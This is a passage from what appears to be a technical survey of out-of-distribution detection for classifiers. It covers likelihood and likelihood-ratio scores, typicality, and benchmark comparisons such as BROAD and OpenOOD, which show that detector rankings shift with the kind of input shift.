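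They give a numerical example to show that a very small error is enough. Suppose P produces a million inputs equally often and Q produces 10,000 others. A model of P takes 1% of the probability from the million inputs and divides it equally among the 10,000.

- Each input from P now has a probability of 0.99 × 10⁻⁶ instead of 10⁻⁶.
- Each input from Q has a probability of 0.01/10,000 = 10⁻⁶.
- The average log-likelihood of ID data falls only from −13.8155 to about −13.8255.

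The model now assigns every OOD input a higher likelihood than every ID input, so its AUROC is 0%, although the true P would give 100%. It is still a good generator, because 99% of its samples are inputs that P can produce. If Q had only 100 inputs, misplacing 0.01% of the probability would be enough for the same result.

This explanation requires the OOD inputs to occupy a much smaller region than the ID inputs. Zhang and colleagues consider that plausible because far more combinations of pixels produce a textured picture than a smooth one. At the extreme, there are only about 17 million solid-colour images with standard colour values, while random noise can produce any possible image. House numbers would have to occupy an extremely small region, because Glow assigns them so much higher a density than the ID images.

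Zhang and colleagues also object that, under the typical-set hypothesis, the supports of CIFAR-10 and house numbers overlap, so no detector could separate them perfectly. This objection is weak because the unavoidable error may be negligible. For example, a cluster of OOD points at the centre of the 3,072-dimensional Gaussian lies entirely within the support of P, but flagging everything within 50 units of the centre would catch the cluster with almost no false alarms.

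Another objection is that the typical set is arbitrary. In a sequence of 100 independent digits, each 1 with probability 75% and 0 otherwise, the most probable outcome is all ones, but a typical sequence has about 75 ones. Replacing one sequence of 75 ones in the typical set with the all-ones sequence keeps the set the same size and raises its total probability, because the all-ones sequence is 3²⁵, or about 850 billion, times as probable as the one it replaces. Size and probability under the training distribution P therefore give no reason to flag the all-ones sequence and accept the other. Doing so is justified only if we assume that the shifted distribution Q is more likely to produce a simple pattern than one particular irregular sequence.

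Li and colleagues point out that whether a point counts as typical also depends on an arbitrary choice of statistic. The centre of a high-dimensional standard Gaussian is atypical in its distance from the centre, which is zero, while most samples with D coordinates lie about √D away. But it is typical in the average of its coordinates, which is close to zero for most samples too.

The success of typicality tests does not settle the dispute. If estimation error makes a model's likelihoods for OOD images too high, a test that flags unusually high likelihoods will catch those images whether or not the typical-set hypothesis is true. Wang and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet successfully applied typicality to single inputs for ID distributions in general.

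Estimation error has more direct support, at least as a contributing cause. Maximum-likelihood training heavily penalises a model for giving too little probability to real data, but barely penalises it for placing a little elsewhere. *Testing for Typicality with Respect to an Ensemble of Learned Distributions* (2020) measured the effect in an example with a known P. Almost all samples from P lay in the typical set of each learned model, but only about 40% of each model's samples lay in the typical set of P. For images, the best evidence is Zhang and colleagues' PixelCNN++ experiment, in which training against digits fixed the failure with little loss of likelihood on clothing. This shows that a model can fit clothing well without assigning digits high likelihood, but it doesn't establish the true density of digits, which can't be tested directly.

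### Likelihood ratios and their denominators

A likelihood-ratio detector compares the model of P with an explicit alternative:

s(x) = log p_alt(x) − log p_θ(x).

Many papers write the ratio as p_θ(x)/p_alt(x). The detector is optimal if p_θ is accurate and the OOD inputs come from p_alt. The choice of p_alt is therefore an explicit assumption about the OOD distribution Q, and three proposals choose it differently.

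| Proposal | Denominator | Shift that suits it | Shift that can defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues | A model of randomly altered training data | New objects with familiar background statistics | A change of background alone |
| Serrà and colleagues | A general image compressor | Pictures that are simple for their likelihood | Pictures that are hard to compress |
| Schirrmeister and colleagues | A model of a broad collection of images | Other subjects found in that collection | Pictures unlike both collections |

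Ren, Liu and colleagues developed the method in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) for bacterial DNA. When they trained a model on sequences from known bacteria and used its likelihood to detect new classes, the AUROC was only 62.6%. The likelihood depended heavily on the share of the letters G and C in a sequence, which varies from 16.5% to 75% among bacteria and gives little information about the patterns specific to each class.

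Their solution treats an input as a background part x_B and a semantic part x_S, which they assume to be independent. To obtain a model of the background, they replace each letter or pixel value with a random different one at a rate μ, usually 10–20%, and train a second model on the result. The alterations destroy the semantic patterns but should leave the background statistics recognisable. If both models fit the background equally well, it cancels out:

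log [p_θ(x) / p_alt(x)] ≈ log p_θ(x_S) − log p_alt(x_S).

With clothing as the ID data and handwritten digits as the OOD data, the AUROC rose from 9.1% for likelihood to 99.6% for the ratio. The method did not use digits in training, but Ren and colleagues chose its settings using another OOD dataset of letter images. They also show that simulated OOD data can be used to choose the settings.

Cancelling the background removes useful evidence when the background is what has changed, and it can also make detection worse for new objects. *Resultant* (2024) calculates how much the ratio widens the gap between the average ID and OOD scores. The gain is the average log-likelihood under the background model, log p_alt, over OOD inputs minus its average over ID inputs, so it is positive only if the OOD average is higher. That is plausible for house numbers when the ID data are CIFAR-10 pictures.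 If the roles are reversed, plain likelihood already separates the two in the right direction, and the background correction may narrow the gap. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) adds that a user still has to identify the background statistics and train a model of them.

Serrà and colleagues, in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019), use a compressor in place of a second trained model. A compressor that stores a picture in L(x) bits acts like a distribution with probabilities proportional to 2^(−L(x)), so the score is −log₂ p_θ(x) − L(x). Among the sequences of 100 digits, the all-ones sequence has a −log₂ p of 41.5 bits, and a sequence with 75 ones has 81.1. If a compressor needs 10 bits for the all-ones sequence and 100 for an irregular sequence with 75 ones, the scores are 31.5 and −18.9. The all-ones sequence is now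 the suspicious one, as in a typicality test, but here the explicit reason is that the compressor's distribution favours simple patterns.

According to Zhang and colleagues, Schirrmeister and colleagues (2020) trained the alternative model on a broad collection such as 80 Million Tiny Images. This choice suits a user who expects ordinary photographs of other subjects. It helps little in detecting a scanner fault that produces patterns absent from both collections, because the score then depends on how each model happens to extrapolate. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the best alternative depends on which shifts matter.

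### Whether classifiers answer the wrong question

Li and colleagues object to classifier-based detectors whatever score they use, because the features and logits may not contain the information needed to recognise new classes.

Li and colleagues tested this with two ResNets and two vision transformers trained on ImageNet-1K, using new classes, textures and nature photographs as OOD data. For each model and OOD dataset, they trained a linear classifier on features from ID and OOD images and tested it on held-out examples. This "oracle" has information that no ordinary detector has, but it still could not completely separate the harder OOD datasets from the ID data. They call the remaining error irreducible for any detector that uses those features, but this is true only for linear classifiers, since a more flexible one might find further differences.

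To measure how much irrelevant features weaken the Mahalanobis score, they then kept only the main directions of variation in the combined ID and OOD features, choosing the number of directions that worked best. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. For one vision transformer, however, the 32 directions chosen for the new classes improved detection of those classes but worsened detection of textures and nature photographs.

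Confidence scores had problems with both ID and OOD pictures. Some ImageNet pictures show objects from several classes, so a classifier is unsure about them. When Li and colleagues compared only these ID pictures with pictures of new classes, the AUROC was about 60%. Classifiers were also so confident about striped textures that the scores performed close to chance. Across 14 networks and the three OOD collections, MSP accepted an average of 66.5% of OOD pictures at a threshold that accepted 95% of ID pictures. The results were similar for a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. With the threshold set the same way, MSP accepted 96% of OOD sentence pairs from a collection of image captions.

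Part of this argument restates the problem of a mistaken prior. If the features contain the necessary information but the score gives it too little weight, a better assumption about Q would fix the detector. The experiment with 32 directions shows this, because the best directions depended on the OOD collection. The pictures with several objects are a similar case. Li and colleagues count them as ID, so high uncertainty about them is an error, but Guille-Escuret and colleagues included such pictures in their benchmark as a kind of shift, which makes the same uncertainty a success.

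A separate objection is that the features may lack the information needed to detect a shift. If dogs and cats have the same features, no prior over shifts can help a detector that uses only those features. A different network might still separate them, so this limit is less absolute than the impossibility theorems. But the choice of training classes does involve an assumption about shifts, which is that new classes will differ from the old ones in the same ways the old ones differ from each other. Larger networks reduce the problem slowly. Even the largest network Li and colleagues tested, pretrained on internet-scale data, had an oracle error of more than 5% on the new classes.

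Li and colleagues recommend estimating the probability that an input is OOD, which rises with the likelihood ratio p(x|OOD)/p(x). This is the right quantity, but computing it requires p(x|OOD), the distribution of OOD inputs. They acknowledge that the user decides what counts as OOD and that representative examples are often unavailable. Their proposal therefore also needs a prior over shifts.

### Regularity, abnormality and pretraining

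Seleznova and colleagues divide detectors by what they look for. Regularity-based detectors assume that ID data occupy a compact or structured region of some feature space and flag whatever lies outside it. This group includes Mahalanobis, nearest neighbours and GradPCA, which Seleznova and colleagues propose. For each image, GradPCA calculates how the network's output would change with each parameter, and flags the image if this pattern of changes differs from the main patterns in the training data. Abnormality-based detectors, including MSP, ODIN and energy, look for behaviour thought to be typical of OOD inputs, such as low confidence or unusual activations.

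Seleznova and colleagues compared two networks with similar designs and accuracy for each ID collection. One was first trained to learn general features (pretraining) on ImageNet-21K, a larger collection with about 21,000 categories, and the other was trained only on the ID data. The table shows AUROCs averaged over six OOD collections for CIFAR-100 and four for ImageNet.

| ID data and network | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbours | ODIN | Energy |
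|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, pretrained | 90.7% | 92.2% | 84.2% | 85.5% |
| CIFAR-100, not pretrained | 83.7% | 83.9% | 83.7% | 84.3% |
| ImageNet, pretrained | 74.7% | 73.0% | 66.3% | 67.6% |
| ImageNet, not pretrained | 43.6% | 61.3% | 82.6% | 83.9% |

Pretraining favoured the regularity-based scores in both cases, and on ImageNet it reversed the ranking. The paper also contains a sentence recommending regularity-based detectors for networks without pretraining, which contradicts these results. Seleznova and colleagues suggest that general-purpose features suppress the irregularities that abnormality-based detectors rely on. That fits the ImageNet results, where energy did much worse with pretraining, but energy improved slightly on CIFAR-100.

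GradPCA is one exception to this pattern. It is regularity-based, but it reached 90.2% on the ImageNet network without pretraining, well above energy. The paired networks also differed in depth, so pretraining may not explain the whole difference.

The advantage probably arises because a network that has learned to distinguish thousands of categories keeps more of the differences between familiar and new classes. New classes are then more likely to have unusual features, as distance scores require. Pretraining can also expose a network to the new classes before it is tested on them. Li and colleagues found that the AUROC of MSP on ImageNet-OOD, a collection of new classes, jumped for networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K, while their accuracy on ImageNet-1K barely changed. The pictures in ImageNet-OOD come from ImageNet-21K, so those networks had already trained on the "new" classes.

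## How detectors perform on different kinds of shift

If each score suits some shifts and not others, the ranking of detectors should change when the OOD data change. Tajwar and colleagues tested this in 2021, when papers usually introduced a detector by showing that it outperformed earlier ones on a few chosen datasets. They paired three ID collections (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and house numbers) with seven OOD collections and excluded pairs with overlapping classes, which left 16 pairs. They used the ResNet-34 network design throughout and did not use OOD samples to choose settings. The table counts the pairs on which one detector had a higher AUROC than another.

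| Comparison | Wins out of 16, full training set | Wins out of 16, 10% of the training set |
|---|---|---|
| ODIN over MSP | 14 | 13 |
| Mahalanobis over MSP | 14 | 7 |
| Mahalanobis over ODIN | 12 | 3 |

No detector beat another in all 16 comparisons, and changing the amount of training data reversed two of the three results. Tajwar and colleagues attribute the decline of the Mahalanobis score to its covariance matrix, which is hard to estimate from little data. A ResNet-34 has 512 features, so the matrix has about 131,000 distinct entries to estimate, while a tenth of CIFAR-10 is only 5,000 pictures.

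The counts changed again when ODIN and the Mahalanobis score were tuned on OOD samples. With this tuning and 10% of the training data, ODIN beat MSP on all 16 pairs. The impossibility proofs do not rule out one detector beating another on every shift in a finite list.

Two years later, *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compared 40 methods under a common protocol and again found no single best method. The table shows AUROCs for four detectors that work with an ordinary classifier. ASH, the newest of them, sets most of an image's feature values to zero before computing the logits.

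| Detector | CIFAR-10, near-OOD | CIFAR-10, far-OOD | ImageNet-1K, near-OOD | ImageNet-1K, far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.0% | 90.7% | 76.0% | 85.2% |
| Nearest neighbours | 90.6% | 93.0% | 71.1% | 90.2% |
| Mahalanobis | 84.2% | 89.7% | 55.4% | 74.3% |
| ASH | 75.3% | 78.5% | 78.2% | 95.7% |

ASH is the worst of the four detectors on CIFAR-10 and the best on ImageNet-1K. But the two halves of the table differ in training data, network and OOD data, so this reversal has several possible causes. Only the OOD pictures differ between the two ImageNet columns, so comparing them is cleaner. The nearest-neighbour score is 4.9 points below MSP on near-OOD pictures and 5.0 points above it on far-OOD pictures.

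### One network and five kinds of shift

Guille-Escuret and colleagues made the same kind of comparison over a much wider range of shifts with their benchmark, BROAD. Its five kinds of shift, described above, cover twelve datasets, counting each attack algorithm as one dataset. They ran 17 detectors on a vision transformer and a ResNet-50, both trained to classify ImageNet-1K. None of the detectors used OOD samples, although ODIN's default settings came from tests on new classes.

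The original Mahalanobis score combines distances computed at every layer of the network, using weights learned from OOD samples. To avoid using such samples, Guille-Escuret and colleagues tested versions that use only the last layer, only the first block of layers, or an equal average over all layers.

The next table shows AUROCs on the vision transformer, with the best of the 17 detectors for each kind of shift in bold. It includes two detectors not described yet. DICE computes the logits from only the most important connections in the classifier's final layer. D_α, from the DOCTOR method, resembles MSP but uses the probabilities of all the classes.

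| Detector | New classes | Attacks | Synthetic images | Corruptions | Several labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, last layer | **97.38%** | 74.75% | 68.98% | 83.29% | 63.41% |
| Mahalanobis, all layers | 89.17% | **85.64%** | 72.45% | **95.55%** | 26.06% |
| DICE | 55.70% | 78.29% | **77.84%** | 86.67% | 61.23% |
| D_α | 91.27% | 58.62% | 64.95% | 81.57% | **72.49%** |
| MSP | 90.56% | 58.45% | 64.78% | 78.62% | 71.93% |
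| Energy | 95.52% | 59.72% | 65.91% | 83.83% | 71.27% |

Four different detectors come first in the five columns. The all-layer Mahalanobis score is the best of the 17 on attacks and corruptions and the worst on pictures with several labels. Its 26% on those pictures means that it usually rates a picture of, for example, a banana next to a cup as less anomalous than an ordinary ImageNet picture. It reached 47% on the control pictures, which show only one of the relevant classes, so most of the failure comes from the extra object and little from the change of source.

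The results do not support attributing this detector's success on corruptions to the early layers, which respond to fine detail. The version that uses only the first block of layers had an AUROC of 31% on corruptions and 7% on snow.

CADET, which compares a network's responses to several altered copies of a picture, shows an even larger contrast. On the vision transformer, it scored 98% on blur and 8% on nature photographs of new classes.

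Guille-Escuret and colleagues conclude that detectors reliably catch only the shifts they were designed for. Like most detectors in the test, DICE comes from research on new classes. On the vision transformer, however, it performs close to chance on new classes and is the best detector of synthetic images. So the prior that a score implies also depends on the network, and can differ from the one its designers intended.

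### Variation within a kind of shift

The five categories are themselves mixtures. The synthetic images, for example, come from two generators, BigGAN and Stable Diffusion, and the best detector depends on which one made the image. On the vision transformer, DICE had an AUROC of 86% on BigGAN images and 69% on Stable Diffusion images, while the all-layer Mahalanobis score had 54% on BigGAN images and 91% on Stable Diffusion images.

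Results on new classes vary just as much. On the ResNet-50, MSP reached 88% on the nature photographs but only 29% on ImageNet-O, another collection of new classes. The last-layer Mahalanobis score reached 63% on the nature photographs and 84% on ImageNet-O. The pictures in ImageNet-O were chosen because a ResNet-50 labels them with high confidence, so a detector based on confidence, such as MSP, was bound to do badly. They are real photographs, but selecting them this way resembles the proofs, in which someone chooses Q after looking at the detector.

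A detector's measured performance also depends on the definition of success. The vision transformer still classified 76% of the artificially brightened pictures correctly, so many flags on them would be unnecessary. MSP had an AUROC of 63% at separating all brightened pictures from ordinary ones, but 92% at separating misclassified brightened pictures from correctly classified ordinary ones. But for attacks and corruptions, Guille-Escuret and colleagues found that the detectors ranked in much the same order under either definition.

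### Separating new classes from changes in appearance

Pictures of new classes usually come from a different source than the training data, so they differ in style as well as subject. Yang and colleagues built ImageNet-OOD to remove most of the difference in style. They took candidates from ImageNet-21K, which has the same origin as ImageNet-1K, and discarded classes that overlapped with the ID classes in meaning or appearance. After about 26 hours of manual selection and review, they had 31,807 pictures from 637 classes.

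They then tested nine detectors on 13 convolutional networks. The first column of AUROCs below uses OpenImage-O, a collection of new classes from another source, and the second uses ImageNet-OOD. The third also uses ImageNet-OOD for the new classes, but its ID pictures are sketches of ImageNet-1K classes, so a good detector of new classes should accept the sketches. ViM combines the logits with a measure of how far an image's features lie outside the main directions of the training features.

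| Detector | OpenImage-O against ImageNet-1K | ImageNet-OOD against ImageNet-1K | ImageNet-OOD against sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.6% | 79.8% | 46.4% |
| Maximum logit | 87.9% | 80.5% | 41.0% |
| ViM | 88.9% | 79.8% | 31.8% |
| ASH | 90.1% | 79.5% | 41.8% |
| Nearest neighbours | 76.0% | 59.3% | 26.3% |

ASH beats MSP by 5.5 points on OpenImage-O but loses to it by 0.3 on ImageNet-OOD, where the best of the nine detectors was only 0.9 points ahead of MSP. Much of the progress since MSP on the usual benchmarks may therefore come from detecting unfamiliar sources better. Every AUROC in the last column is below 50%, so the detectors usually rate a sketch of a known object as more suspicious than a photograph of an unknown one. This suits a user who wants to detect any change in the input, but not one looking for new classes.

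Distance from the training data does not fully explain why some detectors do better on sketches and artworks than on the new classes in ImageNet-OOD. Yang and colleagues tested this with ImageNet-R, a collection of artistic renditions of ImageNet classes. They used a network trained on unrelated photographs to measure each picture's distance from its closest ImageNet-1K picture. At similar distances, Energy, ViM and ReAct (a detector that clips unusually large feature values) still detected the renditions better than the new classes.

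They also ran detectors on ResNet-50 networks with random weights. Such a network hasn't learned which pictures are familiar, so every AUROC should be about 50%. This held for ImageNet-OOD, but the detectors scored blurred pictures as more out-of-distribution than ordinary ones, and noisy pictures as less so. Part of what a detector measures therefore comes from the image and the network's design, not from training.

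In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024) replaced the division into two kinds of shift with a scale. They argue that there is no exact point at which a picture becomes OOD, but that one can measure how far it has shifted. Their subtitle refers to the sorites paradox, in which nobody can say how many grains must be removed before a heap of sand stops being a heap.

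Their method uses CLIP, whose features represent pictures and texts in a common space:

1. Write descriptions that combine a subject with a style, such as a particular animal in a blurry photograph.
2. Learn a rotation of the feature space after which one half of the coordinates changes mainly with the subject and the other half mainly with the style.
3. Apply the same rotation to the features of pictures.
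4. In each half separately, measure a picture's distance from nearby ImageNet-1K pictures, and divide the distances into eight levels.

To check the separation, they classified ImageNet-1K pictures using each half alone. The subject half was 67% accurate, close to the 70% of the full features, and the style half was 7% accurate, so the separation is good but incomplete.

Long and colleagues sorted 11.6 million ImageNet-21K photographs into the resulting 64 cells and tested eight detectors on a ResNet-50. Because ImageNet-21K contains few strong changes of style, they also generated pictures in 51 styles, including watercolour, pixel art and papercut. The table shows the average change in a detector's AUROC, in percentage points, with each additional level of shift. GradNorm is a score based on the size of the network's gradients.

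| Detector | New subject, photographs | New style, photographs | New subject, generated pictures | New style, generated pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | +5.59 | −1.95 | +2.33 | +0.23 |
| Nearest neighbours | +6.64 | −2.18 | +3.30 | +1.71 |
| Mahalanobis | +3.50 | −1.98 | +2.71 | +2.91 |
| GradNorm | +1.27 | −0.56 | +2.85 | −0.72 |

For the photographs, the subject matters most. MSP gains about 39 points between the first level and the eighth, and unusual style makes new subjects slightly harder to detect. This seems to contradict Yang and colleagues, who found detectors more sensitive to appearance. The results on generated pictures suggest that both findings can be right, because a mild change of style obscures the subject, while a drastic one is enough by itself to make a picture look suspicious. The sketches and artworks that Yang and colleagues used are drastic changes. For the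 Mahalanobis score on generated pictures, an extra level of style has a larger effect than an extra level of subject.

The photographs are spread unevenly across the grid, which makes it harder to separate the effects of subject and style. Only 898 of the 11.6 million combine the most unfamiliar subjects with the most familiar style, and none combine the most familiar subjects with the most unfamiliar style.

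For text classifiers, too, the better detector depends on the kind of shift. Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, compared the classifier's confidence with the text's likelihood under a language model on 14 pairs of English datasets. Likelihood was better at detecting changes in the background of the text, such as its style or domain, and confidence was better at detecting new classes.

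### How the network changes the ranking

Benchmarks differ in more than the kind of shift. In BROAD, replacing the vision transformer with the ResNet-50 changes which detector does best on four of the five kinds of shift.

| Kind of shift | Best on the vision transformer | Best on the ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| New classes | Mahalanobis, last layer (97.4%) | ViM (81.6%) |
| Attacks | Mahalanobis, all layers (85.6%) | Mahalanobis, all layers (71.5%) |
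| Synthetic images | DICE (77.8%) | GradNorm (65.6%) |
| Corruptions | Mahalanobis, all layers (95.6%) | DICE (91.4%) |
| Several labels | D_α (72.5%) | MSP (67.5%) |

Some of the pattern holds across networks. The all-layer Mahalanobis score ranks 1st on attacks and 17th on images with several labels on both the vision transformer and the ResNet-50. On the other three kinds of shift, in the column order of the first BROAD table, it ranks 13th, 2nd and 1st on the vision transformer, and 11th, 4th and 7th on the ResNet-50.

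Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, varied both the network and the severity of the shift. They tested 22 scores on VGG-13, an older convolutional network, and on a pretrained vision transformer, using four ID datasets, several training methods and five random seeds. They used CLIP to measure how far each OOD dataset was from the ID data, then grouped the OOD datasets into near, mid and far. House numbers, for example, are mid for CIFAR-10 but far for TinyImageNet, which has more varied classes.

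The table lists the scores that were most often statistically indistinguishable from the winner in each setting.

| Task | VGG-13 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Finding misclassified ID pictures | Scores from class probabilities, such as MSP | Scores from class probabilities, such as MSP |
| Near-OOD | Energy and maximum logit | No consistent family |
| Mid-OOD | Position relative to class averages or boundaries, and energy | Error in reconstructing the features from their main patterns |
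| Far-OOD | Position relative to class averages or boundaries, and guided nearest neighbours | The part of the features outside the main directions, as in ViM, and pNML, a score from class probabilities |

Both columns change from row to row, so the severity of the shift matters on either network. The columns also differ from each other in every row except the first. The groups are somewhat uncertain because Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier didn't correct for the many comparisons they made. A correction could add scores to a group but not remove any, so a score missing from the table wasn't necessarily worse.

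They link the difference between networks to neural collapse, in which the features of each class tend to contract towards a single point during training. VGG-13 showed strong collapse and the vision transformer weak collapse. When a class is nearly a point, an input's distance from that point is a natural measure of how unfamiliar the input is, but a class that stays spread out needs a different description. Across their networks, differences in the degree of collapse correlated with differences in detector rankings, with coefficients between 0.37 and 0.70, though they do not claim that collapse causes the rankings.

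*One Model, Many Behaviors* isolates the effect of training by comparing 56 ResNet-50s, all trained on ImageNet but with different recipes, including altered images, adversarial examples and longer schedules. The study ran 21 detectors on each network with eight OOD collections in four categories: near, far, extreme (handwritten digits and clothing) and synthetic (imitations of problems such as sensor failures). It then measured how much of the variation in AUROC came from the recipe, the detector, the category of OOD data, and their interactions.

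The category alone accounts for 34.2% of the variation. This figure measures how much harder some categories are for detectors on average, not the share of ranking changes that the shift causes, because a category that lowers every AUROC equally leaves the ranking unchanged. The interaction between recipe and detector, which does change rankings, accounts for 21.1%. The interaction of all three factors accounts for 8.7%, and 10.6% is unexplained.

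That leaves about 25.5% for four effects combined: the recipe alone, the detector alone, the interaction of recipe and category, and the interaction of detector and category. The last effect measures how much a change of category reorders the detectors on a typical network, and its share must be below 25.5%. The study doesn't include attacks or pictures with several labels, which produced some of the largest reversals in BROAD.

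ASH and ReAct performed at or near their best with the standard training recipe, which researchers usually use when developing detectors, and worse with others. *One Model, Many Behaviors* attributes this to their reliance on particular patterns of feature values, which newer recipes change. The score of GRAM, which uses statistics from many layers, fell by only 1.7 points on average when the recipe changed.

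### Changing the in-distribution data

The likelihood ratio q(x)/p(x) also changes when the ID data change and the OOD pictures stay the same. De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026), in *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*, studied this with vision-language models, whose list of classes is easy to replace. They ran seven detectors on 17 ID datasets, including birds, food, satellite images and line drawings. Some tests used each dataset's usual OOD collections, and others used the same ImageNet-based OOD collections throughout.

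With CLIP, every detector failed badly on at least one dataset. Even the detector with the best worst-case result accepted 89% of OOD pictures on its hardest dataset, at a threshold that accepted 95% of ID pictures. In a smaller comparison of three vision-language models, changing the model also changed which detector was best in 7 of 13 settings.

De la Jara and colleagues trace many of the reversals to two quantities, level and sharpness. A vision-language model computes the similarity between a picture and the name of each class. The level is the highest of these similarities, and the sharpness is the highest minus the average. Suppose one picture has similarities of 0.30, 0.28 and 0.26 to three class names, and another has 0.22, 0.10 and 0.10. The first has the higher level (0.30 against 0.22), but the second has the greater sharpness (0.08 against 0.02). A detector that flags low levels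 is therefore more likely to flag the second picture, and one that flags low sharpness is more likely to flag the first.

MCM, the version of MSP for these models, depends almost entirely on sharpness, since it too uses only the gaps between the values. The maximum logit measures the level. When the ID data were photographs of 200 bird species, the level separated them well from other pictures. In one test, the maximum logit accepted only 2% of OOD pictures as ID, while MCM accepted 23%. Sharpness was more useful on ImageNet, because a typical picture there matches one of the thousand class names much better than the rest, while OOD pictures match none of them distinctly.

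NegLabel, a third type of detector, compares the picture with both the class names and words from outside the list of classes. It takes these outside words from WordNet, a large English dictionary of related concepts, and flags pictures that match them. The words in effect describe the expected Q. NegLabel accepted 13.1 percentage points fewer OOD pictures than MCM on ImageNet, but 6.8 points more on CIFAR-100 and 38.4 points more on handwritten digits. Yet about 90% of the words it chose were the same each time, so its description of Q hardly changed between tasks.

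### Whether experimental details explain the reversals

The kind of shift may not be responsible for these results. Szyc, Walkowiak and Maciejewski (2023), in *Why Out-of-Distribution Detection Experiments Are Not Reliable*, argue that details such as the random seed or the split between training and test data can change how detectors rank without changing the classifier's accuracy. If so, retraining the network might make some published reversals in ranking disappear.

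In their OpenOOD tests, Zhang and colleagues repeated each experiment on CIFAR and ImageNet-200 (200 of the ImageNet-1K classes) with three training runs, which helps to judge how stable the results are. Some were unstable. On CIFAR-10 with near-OOD images, the standard deviation of the AUROC between runs was 2.4 points for the Mahalanobis score and 1.9 points for ODIN, so the 1.3-point gap between the two means little.

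Other reversals are much larger than this variation. On ImageNet-200, MSP beat the nearest-neighbour score on near-OOD pictures (83.3% to 81.6%) but lost to it on far-OOD pictures (90.1% to 93.2%). The standard deviations of these figures were between 0.06 and 0.22 points. Although there were only three runs, chance differences between them are unlikely to explain gaps of 1.8 and 3.0 points.

A detector's implementation can affect its results more than the seed does. In the OpenOOD results for ImageNet-1K, GRAM was among the weakest detectors, with AUROCs of 61.7% on near-OOD images and 79.7% on far-OOD images. *One Model, Many Behaviors* used an implementation that follows the original method more closely and includes the intermediate layers, and there GRAM had the second-best average rank of 21 detectors. The two studies also used different networks and OOD data, so the implementation may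 not explain the whole difference.

Scaling every image's features to the same length first makes the Mahalanobis score work better. In Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier's tests on ImageNet models, the scaled version was the best detector in 34% of cases and the original in 6%. The original's weak results therefore don't show that distance-based detection fails on ImageNet.

These details cannot explain the largest reversals in BROAD. Within each network, Guille-Escuret and colleagues used the same weights and implementation for every kind of shift. A bad seed or a poor implementation might weaken a detector, but it would not by itself make the detector the best of 17 on corruptions and the worst on several labels. The ID test pictures did change for several labels, where they came only from the 17 classes that could appear in the OOD pictures. A new training run could easily reverse the smaller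 differences in BROAD, such as D_α's 0.6-point lead over MSP on several labels.

A better network can improve the results for every kind of shift, but it does not make one score best for all of them. In the theory, each combination of score and network is a separate detector, since changing the network changes s(x). BROAD includes 34 such detectors. For each of the five kinds of shift, the best detector uses the vision transformer, but these five detectors use four different scores.

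### What benchmarks can say about the theorem

The failures in BROAD illustrate the impossibility theorem but do not prove it, because a better score might have avoided them. A new detector could have the highest AUROC in every column without contradicting the theorem, which implies that the detector would still fail on some other shift.

The Neyman–Pearson lemma implies that rankings can reverse whenever two shifts have different likelihood ratios, as blur and an unfamiliar animal almost certainly do. But it does not determine how much a detector must give up on one shift to do well on the other. In the camera example, a false-alarm rate of 10% was enough to catch 80% of the inputs from each shift. Nobody knows q(x)/p(x) for real pictures, so a benchmark cannot show how much of the gap between detectors is unavoidable and how much comes from scores that are poor for both shifts.

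## Whether combining or selecting detectors escapes the limit

Proposition 1, which constructs a shift that leaves a score's distribution unchanged, also applies to ensembles and selectors, even if their component detectors fail on different shifts. A rule that combines the scores s₁(x), …, sₖ(x) of one input into a single number is itself a score computed from x. So is a rule that picks one of the k detectors for each input and uses its score.

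A single shift can defeat every combination of the same k scores. The construction is the same, except that it moves probability between inputs that share all k scores. Each set of k values is then as common under Q as under P, so any formula applied to them has an AUROC of 50%. Adding scores leaves fewer inputs that share them all, but many still do. Fourteen scores stored as 32-bit numbers have at most 2^448 combinations of values, while there are 2^1,204,224 possible colour images of 224 × 224 pixels.

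The proof assumes that the designer fixes the detector first and that Q can then be any distribution. It therefore doesn't cover methods that receive information about Q before the detector is fixed. Without such information, a method can be guaranteed to work only on some shifts.

An ensemble built only from in-distribution data can still be useful, because it changes the implicit assumption about how likely each shift is. In the camera example, choosing between the two rules by coin toss catches 40% of each shift, while either rule alone misses one shift completely.

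### BROAD's mixture over existing scores

Guille-Escuret and colleagues built an ensemble of this kind for BROAD. For the vision transformer, it uses eight scores: MSP, the maximum logit, ODIN, DICE, GradNorm, CADET, and the last-layer and all-layer Mahalanobis scores. They chose the scores without using OOD samples. When several scores were highly correlated on ordinary ImageNet pictures, they preferred the one that best identified the classifier's mistakes. They also dropped two scores that were close to chance at that task.

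They then fitted a Gaussian mixture, a sum of bell-shaped clusters, to the joint distribution of the eight scores for the correctly classified pictures in a held-out set of 45,000. They tried between 1 and 20 clusters and chose 10, again because that number was best for identifying mistakes on ID pictures. The ensemble flags a picture when its combination of scores has a low density under the mixture.

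A combination of scores can be rare even if each score is ordinary. Suppose two scores each follow a standard normal distribution on ID data, with a correlation of 0.9. If an input has scores of 1.5 and −1.5, each score is ordinary on its own, since about 13% of ID inputs are at least that far from the mean on that score. But the two scores almost never differ this much, and fewer than one ID input in a billion has a pair of scores with a density this low.

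The table compares the ensemble's AUROCs on the vision transformer with those of the last-layer Mahalanobis score, which has the highest average of the 17 single detectors. The last column shows the best single detector for each kind of shift.

| Kind of shift | Ensemble | Mahalanobis, last layer | Best single detector for this kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| New classes | 94.97% | 97.38% | 97.38% |
| Attacks | 82.67% | 74.75% | 85.64% |
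| Synthetic images | 78.45% | 68.98% | 77.84% |
| Corruptions | 92.76% | 83.29% | 95.55% |
| Several labels | 73.27% | 63.41% | 72.49% |
| Average | 84.42% | 77.56% | 85.78% |

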